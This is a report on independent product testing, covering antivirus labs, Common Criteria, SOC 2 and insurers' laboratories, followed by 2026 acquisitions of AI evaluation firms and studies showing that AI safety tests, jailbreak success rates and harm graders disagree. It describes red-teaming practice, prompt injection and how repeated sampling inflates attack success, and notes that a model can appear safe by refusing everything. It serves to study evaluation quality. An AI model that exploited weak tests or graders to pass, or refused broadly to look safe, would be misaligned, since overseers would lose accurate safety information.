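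Vendors know their products well and may notice that a laboratory has set one up incorrectly. But NSS Labs, a testing company that belonged to AMTSO, argued that advance notice was like giving vendors the answers before the test. The strength of this objection depends on how much the test plan reveals. A laboratory could publish its procedure but keep its malicious programs secret, just as MLCommons keeps half of its prompts secret.

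NSS was already in a dispute with CrowdStrike, which had sued in February 2017 to stop it from publishing a report that rated CrowdStrike's Falcon product poorly. CrowdStrike argued that the testing was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software illegally, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). It also claimed that publication would misappropriate its trade secrets, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*. A judge refused to block the report, and NSS published it during a major security conference.

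In September 2018 NSS sued three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with AMTSO, under American competition law. It accused the vendors of conspiring to boycott its tests and of using licence terms to stop it from buying their products for public testing. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike, Symantec and AMTSO denied the conspiracy.

NSS and CrowdStrike reached a confidential settlement in May 2019. NSS retracted its 2017 result for Falcon, admitted that it was inaccurate and apologised. The retraction gives some support to the vendors' argument that they should be able to review a test before the results are published, but outsiders can't tell how much NSS was correcting a bad test and how much it was escaping an expensive lawsuit.

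The case against AMTSO continued and raised the question of who should write testing rules. American law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims if they balance the interests of their members. AMTSO said it qualified but conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that such a body was balanced. It pointed out that even a 70% voting threshold doesn't guarantee real agreement if one group is large enough. In a body with 40 vendors and 10 laboratories, for instance, vendors have 80% of the votes and can pass a rule that every laboratory opposes.

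The court dismissed NSS's claims in August 2019 without deciding whether AMTSO qualified for the protection. *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, explains that NSS was free to ignore the voluntary standard and that outvoting the testers didn't amount to coercing them. NSS filed an amended complaint in October but dropped the case in December, so no court examined the evidence for a boycott. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a laboratory can in practice ignore a voluntary standard if vendors won't otherwise let it test their products.

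### Common Criteria certification

Governments and banks often buy security products that they can't test for themselves, such as smartcards and the devices that guard a bank's encryption keys. From 1985 to 2000 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested products for government use at the taxpayer's expense. The NSA worked for the buyer, so it had little reason to be lenient. But an evaluation could take two or three years, and Anderson writes that the approved products were always obsolete, which kept the market small and prices high.

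In European countries, vendors instead arranged evaluations with licensed commercial laboratories. In the 1990s the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with a shared one, the Common Criteria, which mostly followed the European approach.

The Common Criteria specify far more than UVM does. A document called a protection profile sets out the security requirements for a class of products, such as smartcards or firewalls, and a second document applies them to a particular product. Evaluation has seven levels, from basic functional testing to a mathematically verified design. The vendor chooses a laboratory and pays it to evaluate the product. The laboratory reports to a government body, which decides whether to issue a certificate. The other participating countries are supposed to recognise that certificate.

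Murdoch, Bond and Anderson argue in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that this arrangement encourages vendors to look for an easy laboratory, perhaps one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business. A government can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work, but the researchers knew of no case where this had happened.

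The common rules didn't produce equally strict tests, either. By 2020, Anderson writes, people in the industry considered Germany almost impossibly difficult and the Netherlands somewhere in the middle, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation cost perhaps three times as much in Germany as in Hungary. Officials couldn't complain publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. This is one expert's description, not a measurement, but it fits the evidence from New York's garages and Gujarat's pollution auditors.

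In the scheme's defence, a government body reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, the laboratory needs a licence, and the report should be public. A case involving PIN pads, the devices on which shoppers type their card's secret code, shows how much the scheme depends on these safeguards.

The relevant protection profile requires a PIN pad to detect or withstand attempts to attach a tapping device. Vendors advertised one model, the Ingenico i3300, as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in its case and use a paperclip to reach a wire carrying unencrypted PINs and card details. The case also had a compartment where the tapping device could be hidden. The researchers couldn't learn which laboratory had tested the PIN pad, and their request for the report was refused.

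A licensed laboratory had tested the PIN pad for a scheme run by APACS, a British banking body, without any government review. APACS called such products "evaluated" instead of "certified". GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it, so it wasn't responsible for the problem. The PIN pad is therefore evidence of what a laboratory may miss when nobody checks its work, and the official scheme might have caught the flaw. But few shops or shoppers would know the difference between "evaluated" and "certified", and GCHQ did little to protect the Common Criteria name.

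Even a strict evaluation can leave out the part that fails. The IBM 4758, a device that protected banks' encryption keys, achieved the highest level under FIPS 140, a related American standard. It had layers of mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to stop anyone from opening it, but the evaluation didn't cover the banking software that controlled how people could use the keys.

That software had a flaw. The device's strongest keys were 112 bits long, made of two 56-bit halves, and it would release a strong key only after encrypting it with another strong key. An attacker could have the device create two 56-bit keys, find each one by trying every possibility, and join them into a 112-bit key that the device accepted. Guessing a whole 112-bit key could take 2¹¹² attempts, but guessing the halves separately took at most 2⁵⁷, which took two days in 2001. The attacker could then have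 the device encrypt its other strong keys with the known one, and decrypt them all without touching the mesh or the sensors.

Vendors can also shape the requirements, because they help write the protection profiles. Anderson says they tend to include what they can do easily and leave out the rest. A profile for cash machines had "elected not to include any security policy". In 2015, groups of companies began writing a single profile for each class of product, with advice from governments and academics, partly to stop vendors from using profiles against their competitors. Anderson thinks that outside Europe, vendors have captured these profiles too. Japanese companies, for example, offer certified fax machines that don't encrypt faxes.

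He credits the scheme with limited success in specialised products such as smartcards. A committee of officials from European intelligence agencies kept those evaluations honest for a while. But Britain, which had helped develop the newer profiles, decided that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security and withdrew in 2019.

Congress's auditors criticised the body that ran the US scheme for providing no evidence that certification made products more secure, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006). They also found that agencies often had to choose between outdated certified versions and uncertified products. Certification may still have prevented some flaws, but nobody had measured whether it did.

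Vendors kept paying for certificates because customers had to ask for them. The US government required evaluated products on networks that carried sensitive information. "We're just going through the motions," Symantec's director of product certification said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). Such a vendor gains nothing by choosing a stricter laboratory unless the buyer looks beyond the certificate.

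A certificate can even reduce the buyer's losses without making anything safer. If a thief exploits a flaw in a certified device and empties a customer's account, the bank can tell a court that it followed industry standards and used an approved product. If the court accepts this, the customer bears the loss, and a lenient certificate protects the bank as well as a strict one. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks asked courts to rely on certification but often withheld the reports, so customers couldn't get an expert to look for gaps. Companies that deploy AI systems would have a similar reason to prefer lenient certificates if courts treated a certificate as proof of reasonable care.

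### SOC 2 reports

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before trusting it with their data. *DocuSend Completes SOC 2 Type I Examination* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the examination as an independent assessment of a service company's controls, which are procedures such as limiting who can open customers' files. The supplier hires the accounting firm that does the examination and usually shares the report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, which makes it hard to compare one accounting firm's work with another's.

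Anderson is scathing about ISO 27001, a similar certificate. He says auditors have to rely on what companies tell them, and that almost all large security breaches happen at companies that have the certificate. The breaches are weak evidence that the certificate doesn't work, because large companies are more likely both to get certified and to attract hackers. It is more worrying that auditors rely on what companies tell them, because a company that doesn't know how to protect its systems may sincerely say that it does.

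The AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, has partnered with AIUC, the start-up that launched the AIUC-1 certificate, to offer an AI certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification could spread quickly because corporate purchasing departments already know how to ask for an accountant's report, but that familiarity wouldn't help them judge whether the tests behind it were any good.

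### Underwriters Laboratories and testing for insurers

American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because the fire risk from electric lightbulbs alarmed them. It became Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit, in 1901 and began approving security products in 1913. An evaluator at such a laboratory spends a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws and then writes a report. The laboratory then approves the product, rejects it or asks for changes.

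If the laboratory approved a dangerous lamp, its founders would have to pay for the fires. Anderson calls the incentives only "somewhat aligned", because insurance laboratories get much of their income from testing fees. His explanation differs from Weil's, which relied on buyers themselves wanting a strict test. Householders couldn't judge a laboratory's methods, but insurers would see claims from thousands of buildings and could hire people who understood the methods. Weil's proposal to have insurers commission AI evaluations would recreate part of this arrangement.

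The insurers started with one shared laboratory, so the history doesn't show that competition made testing strict. It explains why they wanted accurate tests, but it doesn't show how accurate the tests were.

Even a laboratory with the right incentives can fall behind new methods of attack. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but ignored bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to make the lock turn. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a serious threat. Bank vaults certified to withstand ten minutes of attack can now fail much sooner against an angle grinder. Insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. American laboratories seem reluctant to do this, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. An AI certifier would have to decide whether to withdraw a certificate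 far more often, since a new jailbreak can spread online within days.

Insurers have since found another way to judge companies' computer security. A company called Bitsight scans the internet for signs of weakness, such as servers without the latest security updates, and gives each company a score. It doesn't need a company's permission to do this, so companies can't choose a lenient laboratory to test them. Anderson thinks these scores have brought more honesty than most of the schemes that governments and audit firms promote.

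The scores are crude, though, and companies adapt to them. Some have become less willing to sponsor hacking contests for schools, because the scan may find the contest's deliberately vulnerable server and cut the company's score by more than 10%. A similar service could test chatbots on public websites without asking their owners, but it couldn't test unreleased models.

### Losses, reports and the ability to compare

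The table sets out the differences between these markets that seem to have mattered most.

| | Who usually pays the tester | Who bears the loss from a missed fault | Who sees the findings | Who can compare testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug finders such as Coverity | The software company | The software company and its users | The company's own staff | The buyer, during a trial |
| Antivirus laboratories | Often the vendor | The vendor's customers | The public, if the laboratory publishes | Very few customers |
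| Common Criteria | The vendor | Buyers and, in banking, often their customers | The public, if the evaluation is official | Government officials and specialists |
| SOC 2 | The supplier | The supplier and its customers | Customers who request the report | Customers, with difficulty |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Manufacturers, through fees | Insurers, as well as victims | Insurers and the public, at least as a pass or fail | Insurers, from claims |

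A buyer's losses don't encourage better testing unless they affect the person who makes the decision. Coverity's customers suffered when their software crashed, but a manager could still earn a bonus by keeping an old version of the tool. An insurer's managers may also have short-term targets, but their bonuses are more likely to depend on claims, which a laboratory can't eliminate by leaving a test unchanged.

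Publishing reports helps only if somebody can interpret them and has a reason to read them. Official Common Criteria reports are public, yet Anderson says most customers can't tell a certificate under the newer profiles from one under the stricter old rules. A bank customer disputing a fraudulent payment would have good reason to hire an expert to study the report, but banks often refused to hand it over. AI certifiers could let courts see the full report in confidence, so that the people with the most to lose can rely on more than the certificate.

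Being able to compare testers isn't enough either if the people who can do it have other interests. Antivirus vendors knew a lot about the laboratories' methods, but they also wanted good results for their own products. Officials knew which countries were lenient but kept quiet to avoid offending their allies.

Companies that deploy AI systems are in a better position than most of the customers in these markets. A bank could compare red-teaming firms by planting faults in a copy of its chatbot, and it can read their full reports. The bank would also be wise to judge its managers on how quickly they fix serious faults, because judging them on how few faults the tests found would give them the same reason as Coverity's customers to avoid a better test.

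## Takeovers and bundling in the AI evaluation industry

During 2026, buyers acquired or agreed to acquire at least nine companies that sell AI evaluation tools or red-teaming. A bank that chooses an evaluation tool after comparing several may find a year later that the tool has a new owner. Fewer owners might agree more easily on a common method, as the three big chip-tool vendors eventually did, but some of the new owners have a stake in the test results.

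### Who bought whom

Most of the acquired companies combine evaluation with observability, the industry's term for recording step by step what an AI system does while people use it.

| Announced in 2026 | Company sold | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases | |
| March | Helicone | Mintlify | Software documentation | |
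| March | Promptfoo | OpenAI | AI models | |
| April | Galileo | Cisco | Networking, and monitoring through Splunk | |
| August | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Tools for building AI software | |
| August | Arize | Dynatrace | Monitoring | $915 million |
| September | Haize Labs | Beacon | Buying and running small software companies | |
| November | Fiddler | CrowdStrike | Security | $400 million |
| November | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security | $95 million |

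Only the price of Arize comes from the buyer, Dynatrace (2026). CrowdStrike didn't disclose what it agreed to pay, and *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) takes both companies' prices from the Wall Street Journal.

Meta and OpenAI also bought companies in November, but neither acquired company sold an evaluation tool. Meta bought Conductor, which let engineers run several coding agents side by side, and OpenAI bought Pierre, which stores code and tracks changes to it. AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) still counts both deals as part of the same trend.

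The industry is still far from consolidating into three big vendors. When ClickHouse (2026) announced its purchase of Langfuse, it called the market fragmented and counted dozens of competitors.

### What the buyers want

Dynatrace's software detects when a company's applications slow down or crash, but it can't do much about an AI agent that quickly and confidently gives wrong answers. Arize's tools can catch a wrong answer but may not show what caused it. Dynatrace gives the example of an agent that passes its tests and then fails in use because a data source has changed. Finding the cause can take a long time because the engineers who built the agent and the staff who run the servers look at different records. Dynatrace wants to sell them a single product that holds both sets of records. It also wants to gain Arize's users. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Arize Acquisition* points out that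 Arize's open-source software is popular with developers whom Dynatrace's sales staff don't normally reach.

Cisco bought Galileo with much the same plan, and its monitoring business, Splunk, now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. The software scores an agent's answers and can intervene while the agent is working. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* reports that many companies are unsure which of their teams should use such a product.

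CrowdStrike is buying Dreadnode, which tests AI agents before release, and Fiddler, which mostly monitors them afterwards. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds. Fiddler's software traces an agent's decisions, flags made-up answers and keeps records for auditors. CrowdStrike (2026) says customers will be able to prove that an agent stayed within its task.

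CrowdStrike also sells protection for agents while they run, including a switch that stops them. It therefore has the opposite incentive to a paid auditor, because alarming test results may help it sell that protection. This bias is probably safer for the public, but it could waste customers' money, and Coverity found that programmers who get too many false alarms stop reading the reports.

ClickHouse had a simpler reason to buy Langfuse, which already stored all its data in ClickHouse's database. The more tests and conversations Langfuse's customers record, the more database capacity they need.

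OpenAI wanted Promptfoo for Frontier, its platform for building and running agents inside companies. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that tests for security and safety risks had been "the biggest blockers to shipping AI", especially at large companies. OpenAI earns more when customers deploy their agents, so it benefits from making those tests quick to run and easy to document.

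Beacon seems to have bought Haize Labs for its staff. Haize Labs used to red-team models for frontier developers and sell evaluation software to large companies. According to *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026), its staff have become Beacon's research group and will work on AI for the 45 software companies that Beacon owns, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms. Those customers may benefit, but few firms have experience testing frontier models, and Haize Labs now has other work to do.

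### When a model developer owns the test

Promptfoo lets a company send the same questions to models from several developers and compare the answers. OpenAI, one of those developers, now owns it. OpenAI could gain from this without falsifying scores, for example by adding support for rivals' new models a few weeks late or by choosing default tests that its own models handle well. Promptfoo can also use an AI model to grade answers, and the choice of grader could favour one developer's style of answer.

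There is no sign so far that OpenAI has done any of this. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* show that in the five months to January 2026, before the sale, it added support for new models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI as well as OpenAI. In April, after the sale, Promptfoo still advertised comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and named both companies as users. That was only about a month after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do when a rival is winning its customers. Promptfoo's release history is public, so anyone could check whether it starts taking longer to support new models from Anthropic than new models from OpenAI.

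Promptfoo is still under the MIT licence, which offers some protection because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If OpenAI dropped support for its rivals' models, someone else could continue developing the last version that included it. But they would have to keep up with new models and attacks every month, and the 23 people who used to do that work were joining OpenAI. The licence also doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish the features it builds for Frontier.

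Users can at least run Promptfoo on their own computers, so OpenAI doesn't automatically see how a bank's tests of a competing model turned out.

OpenAI's ownership could also make the tests better. Webster and D'Angelo say they will have access to OpenAI's research on its models, which could help them find weaknesses that an outsider would miss. OpenAI can also fix a weakness in the model itself. A company testing its own chatbot might reasonably prefer a tool owned by OpenAI to a strictly neutral one.

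Neutrality matters more when someone outside the company that ran the tests relies on the results. OpenAI (2026) says reports built into Frontier will help companies document their testing and meet expectations on risk and compliance. An insurer that reads such a report relies on OpenAI for both the model and the test. The insurer could ask the company using Frontier to repeat some of the testing with another vendor's tool, which might also find different faults.

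Security and monitoring firms have less reason to favour one developer's models, because they want to sell to users of any model. Techzine's *Cisco strengthens AI observability by acquiring Galileo* reports that Galileo's software worked with models from OpenAI and Anthropic when Cisco bought it. Such firms are more likely to favour their own products, for instance by making an evaluation tool work best with them. This would make it harder for customers to switch to another supplier but wouldn't by itself make a dangerous model look safe.

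A tester can also have ties to a developer without being owned by one. Accenture, whose business Faculty red-teams Anthropic's models, is one of four consultancies that OpenAI enlisted to help companies adopt Frontier, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Accenture might be tempted to please either Anthropic or its main rival, so a reader of Faculty's findings should know about both relationships.

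### What changed after the sale

Buyers usually promise that nothing will change. ClickHouse said Langfuse's core features would stay under the MIT licence and its online service would keep running separately. Dynatrace said it intended to support Phoenix, Arize's open-source evaluation tool, and that nothing would change "immediately" for users. Dynatrace's stated intention doesn't bind it, and it is too early to tell whether either company will keep its promises.

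*Two Acquisitions Deep, Two Still Standing* reports that Helicone went into maintenance mode, so it still gets security updates, bug fixes and support for new models but isn't otherwise being developed. Its new owner made no written commitment to keep it open source.

A new owner can close a service quickly. Meta's purchase of Conductor, which wasn't an evaluation tool, became public on 4 November. Conductor's online service was to stop accepting changes on 13 November and shut down on 20 November, which gave users 16 days to move. A company that lost its evaluation service this way could also lose years of scores unless it had exported them.

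The clearest change after the Promptfoo sale was to OpenAI Evals, an existing product that let customers build and run tests on OpenAI's website. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Evals and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers could no longer edit their tests after the end of October, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 30 November.

This takeover made some customers less dependent on OpenAI's platform, because Promptfoo stores tests in files that customers keep and can run anywhere, whereas Evals stored them on OpenAI's website.

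Moving the tests was harder. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how to rebuild each one by hand, and warns that similarity scores, which measure how close a model's answer is to a reference answer written by the customer, may differ between the two systems. If the customer requires a similarity of 0.80, an answer that scores 0.82 before the move and 0.78 after it goes from passing to failing. OpenAI also tells customers to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses an AI model as the judge. If one company can't guarantee the same score from two tools it owns, rival vendors will have at least as much trouble getting their scores to match.

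### How bundling squeezes independent sellers

A platform bundles evaluation when it includes the tests in a product that customers already pay for, at little or no extra cost. OpenAI plans to build security testing into Frontier. Fiddler will become a module called Falcon Observe on CrowdStrike's security platform, and existing CrowdStrike customers could add it without finding and approving a new supplier.

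When a company's platform includes an evaluation tool at no extra charge, an independent tool is worth buying only if the additional losses it prevents exceed its price. Suppose the bundled tool prevents $60,000 of losses a year, and an independent vendor's tool would prevent those losses and another $30,000, but costs $40,000. The company would pay $40,000 to avoid $90,000 of losses if it had no tool, but it won't pay that much to avoid only another $30,000, so it keeps the bundled tool.

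The company may be right to do this if it bears all the losses. But suppose the faults that only the better tool finds would also cost outsiders $50,000 a year. Then the better tool would prevent another $80,000 of harm for $40,000, and the company still wouldn't buy it. Bundling makes Weil's problem worse, because the independent vendor, which already can't charge for protecting outsiders, now can't charge for most of the basic testing either.

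The history of OpenAI Evals suggests that this squeeze has limits. OpenAI already had an evaluation product on its own platform, alongside its models, but it still bought a start-up's product, Promptfoo, and closed its own. By then more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, and 130,000 were using it each month. The convenience of a built-in product evidently didn't stop the start-up from building one that OpenAI preferred.

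Takeovers may also attract new companies. Webster and D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 and agreed to sell it less than two and a half years later. Sales like this one, or Arize's for $915 million, give people good reason to start evaluation companies even if the big platforms will eventually bundle something similar. But the hope of being bought probably affects what these start-ups build. A buyer such as Dynatrace pays for technology that fills a gap in its platform and for the developers who already use that technology. It has less reason to pay for a reputation for strict, independent judgement, which would be hard to keep after the sale.

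AI Founders suggests that independence could become a selling point for the companies that remain. It is most likely to attract customers who have to convince someone else, such as a bank that has to satisfy its regulator. An engineer who just wants to know whether a chatbot's new version is worse than the previous one may not care who owns the tool.

### Formats are converging anyway

While the companies were changing hands, many of their products already used the same format for records, OpenTelemetry, which is an open standard for recording what software does. The record of a task, called a trace, is divided into steps called spans, each with a start time, an end time and a description. If a customer asks an AI agent for a refund, the trace might have one span for looking up the order, another for calling the payment system and a third for writing the reply. Any monitoring product that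 supports OpenTelemetry can display the trace.

The vendors also need common names for the details, because a program can't compare two records if one calls something "model" and the other calls it "engine". Arize created a set of names for AI systems, called OpenInference, based on OpenTelemetry. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Arize's commercial product uses both. Promptfoo added OpenTelemetry tracing in December 2025, but with OpenTelemetry's own naming conventions for generative AI. ClickHouse says Langfuse supports OpenTelemetry too. So three of the nine companies supported OpenTelemetry, but they used at least two sets of names. Software can translate between the two sets wherever both have a name for the same thing.

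The new owners have little reason to undo this. Dynatrace already contributes to OpenTelemetry and says it will help maintain OpenInference. It also notes that developers can start with the free Phoenix software and later move to Dynatrace's full platform without changing how they record their data. A common format brings data to its paid products, much as Verisity's free rules for testbenches brought customers to its paid tool.

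OpenTelemetry mainly describes what a system did. For writing and running tests, the best-known shared software is Inspect, a free, open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that sets out how the model tackles them and any tools it can use, and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect then saves a log with the model's name, the settings, the full exchanges and the scores. A second evaluator can read the log to see what happened, run the same test on another model, or apply a new scorer to the old answers without running the model again.

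Inspect's owner also sells neither models nor monitoring, so Inspect is unlikely to become a feature of a company's platform. It depends on continued government funding, although its open-source licence would let others take it over.

Two evaluators who run the same Inspect test with the same settings have something close to a common method for that test, because the file contains the questions, the procedure and the scoring rules. But Inspect users, like UVM users, choose which tests to run.

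### What a shared format leaves open

Promptfoo users can change a lot about a test without changing the format. They can limit how many test cases each kind of attack generates, set the minimum passing score and add custom grading rules. Since July 2025, paying customers have also been able to change the grading rules after a red-team test and re-grade the old results.

A bank and a newspaper could use the same chatbot, record 1,000 identical conversations in the same format, and still report different failure rates. If the chatbot recommended a particular investment fund in 50 of them, the bank, whose rules forbid this, would report a failure rate of 5%, while the newspaper, which publishes investment tips, would report no failures. Both would be reporting honestly, because they have different needs. NAND Research similarly says of Arize that the quality of an evaluation depends heavily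 on scoring rules written for the particular field. A common format would let a reader see why the two results differ if the bank and the newspaper published their scoring rules along with their scores.

Shared lists of risks have the same limit. Promptfoo and Dreadnode both sort their findings by the categories of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. A report from either may have a line for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. But one vendor might try five old tricks and the other hundreds of new ones, and a customer who saw only a pass on that line wouldn't know which set the agent had faced.

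Even one vendor's results can change meaning over time. In October 2025, Promptfoo added an attack that it described as up to 50% more effective than some of its older, longer ones. To compare a chatbot's results from before and after that change, a customer would need to know which tool version and attacks produced each result. A good format records this, but someone still has to decide when an old pass is no longer valid.

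## Measurement studies of whether AI safety tests agree

Two competent evaluators can test the same model for the same danger and reach different verdicts, even if neither wants to please the developer. They may set up the test differently, count failures differently, use different graders, or use too few prompts to tell a good model from a bad one. Researchers have measured all of these effects. Much of the evidence on setups comes from tests of ability, which developers publish more often, but safety tests involve the same choices.

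### How the setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not safety, with small puzzle games that have no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. These figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains a similar gap for an earlier version, which scored 99.9% and 62.7%. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features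 its developer designed for it.

A safety evaluator faces the same choice between the standard and adapted setups. To test whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, the adapted setup is more informative, because an attacker will use whatever works best. An evaluator who tried only the standard setup could honestly but mistakenly report that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

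Developers also change their own setups between releases. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, compares how they ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with three tools. For Claude 4, it used all 500 but removed one tool and turned off extended reasoning, which it turned back on for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used 477 tasks. Anthropic averaged some results over 5 attempts and others over 25, while Google used 10 attempts for Gemini 3 and OpenAI used 4 for o3-mini.

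Some of these differences affect scores more than others. Averaging over more attempts makes a score steadier but shouldn't make it higher. Leaving out tasks can change the score by several points. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks could solve from 76% to 81% of all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23. New tools or longer reasoning could have a larger effect. The post's author, who also wrote OpenAI's analysis of the flaws in this test, doesn't think developers are necessarily manipulating their scores. For example, if some test runs fail just before a launch, a company may report the average of the runs that worked.

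### When government institutes ran the same tests

In October and November 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the UK and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions, in the first joint exercise of an international network of such institutes. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

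All three institutes had given the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US had used the same examples. When the institutes shared their code and transcripts, they found that their software differed in how it extracted the model's answers and limited the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The institutes also got different scores on a reading test, and debugging couldn't remove the gap. The UK scored 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. All three results were legitimate, but they measured how well the model does with different amounts of help. A common format would have helped the institutes find the problem in the maths test, but they would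 have needed a common method to agree on the reading score.

The second exercise, in February 2025, did test safety. It covered two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crimes, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes marked the answers in their own languages. Australia and Japan also reran the Chinese and Japanese tests on their own systems. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis.

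*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which nine institutes, without the US, tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Singapore again ran the main tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while others mostly contributed tasks, translations and marking. The exercises are therefore better evidence of whether people agree on how to mark an answer than of whether separate evaluators would reproduce each other's safety results.

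The third exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking puzzles and deliberately changed the setup. The results were more reassuring than those for ARC-AGI-3. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and doubling the limit on the text it could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, solved almost no additional puzzles. More randomness in the model's answers hurt one model but not the other. (The full report and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK institute, disagree about which one.)

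These changes were small, though, and both models did so badly on the harder puzzles that a better setup may not have been able to help much. The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 57% in some but not all of its ten attempts, and the other did so on 49%. An evaluator that tried each puzzle once would get a much lower score than one that counted any success in ten attempts.

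### What an attack success rate counts

Red-teaming firms often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates are often impossible to compare across studies because researchers count successes differently.

One of their examples comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%. They collected 392 replies to each request for the new attack and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single reply for the established attack. If a request has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The new attack may still be better, but a comparison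 with such unequal numbers of tries doesn't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best specialised jailbreak in the original study had succeeded on 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but a vendor could advertise a high success rate just by asking more often than its rivals.

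Another problem is that some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two didn't. The test counts answers to such requests as unsafe, so a model can appear safe by refusing everything.

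### Graders and safety filters

Evaluators usually use software to decide whether an answer is harmful, because a large test can produce more answers than people have time to read. The simplest software searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Evaluators can also use a safety filter, which is a model trained to flag harmful text, or have a general-purpose AI model grade the answers by following written instructions.

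Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight graders from these papers to the same 1,040 answers. Two small Llama models had produced the answers in response to 520 requests, each with a string of odd characters added as a jailbreak. One of the researchers also marked every answer by hand.

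| Who graded the answers | Llama 2: harmful answers | Llama 3: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench filter | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 with the HarmBench filter but more dangerous with OpenAI's filter. If a buyer required a failure rate below 6%, Llama 3 would pass with one filter and fail with the other on the same answers.

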